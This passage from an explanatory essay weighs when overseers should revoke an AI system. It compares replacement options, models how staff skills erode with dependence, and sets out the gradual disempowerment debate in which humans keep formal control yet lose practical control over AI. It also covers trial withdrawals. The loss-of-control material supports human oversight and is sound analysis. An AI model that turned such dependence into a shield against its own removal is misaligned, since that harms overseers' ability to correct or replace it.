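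A company's loss could also be smaller if its rivals lose the AI too, because a company that gives up an AI alone loses some business to rivals who still have it. The expected harm also depends on how many organisations use the model, because a flaw in it may appear in all of them at once.

Another difference is that a company can often go back to an earlier version of a model, or start another copy, whereas no board can reinstate the chief executive as he or she was two years ago. This makes the loss smaller, but the most convenient substitute may have the same fault. Suppose the purchasing AI has an expected harm of $250,000 a year:

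| Replacement | Harm prevented | Loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model | none | none | none |
| An earlier version | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| A different supplier's model | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The model from the different supplier is the best choice here, even though switching to it costs five times as much. A copy would help only if the fault lay outside the model, for instance in tampered instructions.

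### A loss that grows from year to year

A company can lose its ability to work without an AI while the AI stays the same. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen. In the model, people gain skill from the tasks they still do themselves and lose it in proportion to how much they delegate. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. Once their skill is close to zero, even removing the AI hardly restores it, because they have too little left to build on.

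That last result follows from an assumption that people with almost no skill learn almost nothing. This is too pessimistic for an individual, since beginners often learn trades. But beginners need teachers, and a profession that has stopped practising may have few left.

Decline isn't inevitable in every such model. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), the long-run result depends on people's initial skill and reliance on AI, because the two keep influencing each other. An organisation that introduces AI to experienced staff may therefore end up in a different position from one that gives the same AI to novices.

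Revoking an AI becomes more expensive as staff lose the skills to work without it. Suppose the company's purchasing is worth $500,000 a year with the AI. Without it, staff could at first do work worth $400,000 a year, but that figure falls by 10 percent for each year they rely on the AI.

| Years in use | Value of the work without AI | Yearly loss if the company removes the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
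| 1 | $360,000 | $140,000 |
| 2 | $324,000 | $176,000 |
| 3 | $292,000 | $208,000 |
| 5 | $236,000 | $264,000 |
| 7 | $191,000 | $309,000 |

If the expected harm stays at $200,000 a year, it exceeds the loss for the first two years but not after that. Overseers who believed from the start that the loss was $300,000 were badly wrong at first but are about right by year seven, partly because their belief kept the AI in place. Sociologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) repeats the standard example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

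The table gives the loss for a single year. If staff regain their skills after the AI is revoked, the loss shrinks, and revocation may still be worthwhile over a longer period.

The 10 percent is only an illustration. The study of Polish doctors is too weak to supply a real figure, and it lasted months, not years. The calculation also assumes that people would take over the work. If another AI would take over instead, the staff's own skills matter much less, and the loss may fall over time as more suppliers offer good substitutes, as seems to have happened at the Pentagon. Fading skills are most dangerous when the reason for revoking one AI applies to all the others.

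### Whether dependence leads to a loss of control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as dependence on AI grows, people could lose practical control over it even if they keep the formal right to remove it. They start from the claim that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. That need weakens as AI takes over these roles.

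Competition then pushes each organisation to hand over more decisions, because those that keep close human oversight fall behind. Firms also have less reason to train people for work they expect AI to do soon, so human skills may decline before the AI is in place. Officials may still review AI decisions, but Kulveit and colleagues expect those reviews to depend on more AI. They propose laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but warn that the more value such laws sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them.

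On this account, the loss from revoking the AI keeps rising while overseers become less able to judge the expected harm. The loss could eventually become too great to accept, even if they should have revoked the AI years earlier.

In his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson says he thinks the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either require misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people want, or end with a few people holding most of the power rather than with nobody in control. He also argues that people would still own the capital that earns the income, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. In his view, the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and there are few enough of them to coordinate.

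Davidson also argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is well aligned and more competent than people. Under the revocation rule, too, an AI that is very valuable and almost harmless should stay, however much people depend on it. But overseers may be wrong about how harmless it is, and dependence makes that mistake more disruptive to correct.

His suggestion that people can deal with these problems as they emerge is less persuasive. He expects the process to be gradual enough for people to understand it, and expects AI to help find solutions. But waiting can make revocation too expensive if the loss grows in the meantime. In the table above, if overseers first become sure of a $200,000 harm in year five, revocation can no longer pay for itself within the year.

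Jedlička's objection is that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, argue about it and organise to resist, so a trend towards more AI could slow down or reverse.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic partly supports him. A political dispute ended the Pentagon's dependence on Claude within eight months, although adoption figures alone would have suggested that the dependence would grow. But the Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models, so the case shows that a large institution can remove a particular AI, not whether it could do without AI altogether, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

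### Trial withdrawals

Overseers could measure the loss in advance by switching the AI off for a short time. Google does something similar with some of its test servers. According to Google Cloud, other teams were not supposed to rely on these servers, and the support team had 48 hours before it had to look at an outage. Experimental services gradually came to depend on them anyway, and an outage of a few hours caused widespread consternation. Google now takes the servers down on purpose every quarter.

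These exercises reveal unrecorded dependence and also discourage it, because teams that expect an interruption have a reason to prepare for one. An organisation that regularly switched off its AI would give staff practice at the work and find out who could stand in for it.

In the purchasing example, the loss of $100,000 a year is $400 per working day, so a ten-day trial without the AI would cost $4,000. Even if a sudden absence cost five times as much per day as it would with an established replacement, the trial would cost $20,000. Overseers who believed the loss was $300,000 a year would keep an AI whose expected harm was $200,000 a year. If the trial corrected their belief, they would gain $100,000 a year by revoking the AI.

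A trial shutdown of the AI could do far more harm in a hospital or a power grid, where one bad day may cause irreversible damage. Google's *Emergency Response* reports that most of the company's deliberate failures go as planned, so some don't. It would be safer to start by turning the AI off in one department, and to be ready to turn it back on.

The design of a trial also affects its result. In its second experiment, METR let 57 programmers submit their own tasks and randomly chose which ones they had to do without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without it. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The experiment therefore missed much of the work where losing AI would have hurt most. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly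 with higher pay. An employer can avoid part of the problem by choosing which days staff work without AI and counting all the work, including whatever they leave undone.

Even a well-run trial can understate the loss from a permanent removal:

- Staff can make a special effort for a week that they couldn't keep up for a year.
- Plans and documents that the AI prepared earlier remain in use.
- Nothing unusual may happen. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) suggests that people who rely on AI may go on doing routine work acceptably while becoming less able to cope with disruption, so a trial in a quiet week could miss the most serious weakness.

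A trial can also overstate the loss, because staff may postpone work until the AI is back. Suppose they normally process 100 orders a day, but manage 70 on a day without the AI and 115 the day after, when it returns. Comparing the two days suggests a loss of 45 orders, but over both days they processed only 15 fewer than usual. Measuring output for some time after the trial would show how much work was only postponed.

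People also need time to adapt. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that early in a transition, staff may keep checking for Claude's characteristic mistakes while its replacement makes new ones. Those errors should become rarer with experience, but a one-week trial would take place when they are most common. An organisation also won't retrain staff or hire people for a single week, as it would if it were giving up an AI for good.

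Switching the AI off without replacing it shows the effect of its absence, much as a chief executive's hospital stay does. To estimate the loss used in the revocation rule, overseers need to run the intended replacement long enough for people to learn to use it, preferably in some randomly chosen departments while the others keep the AI.
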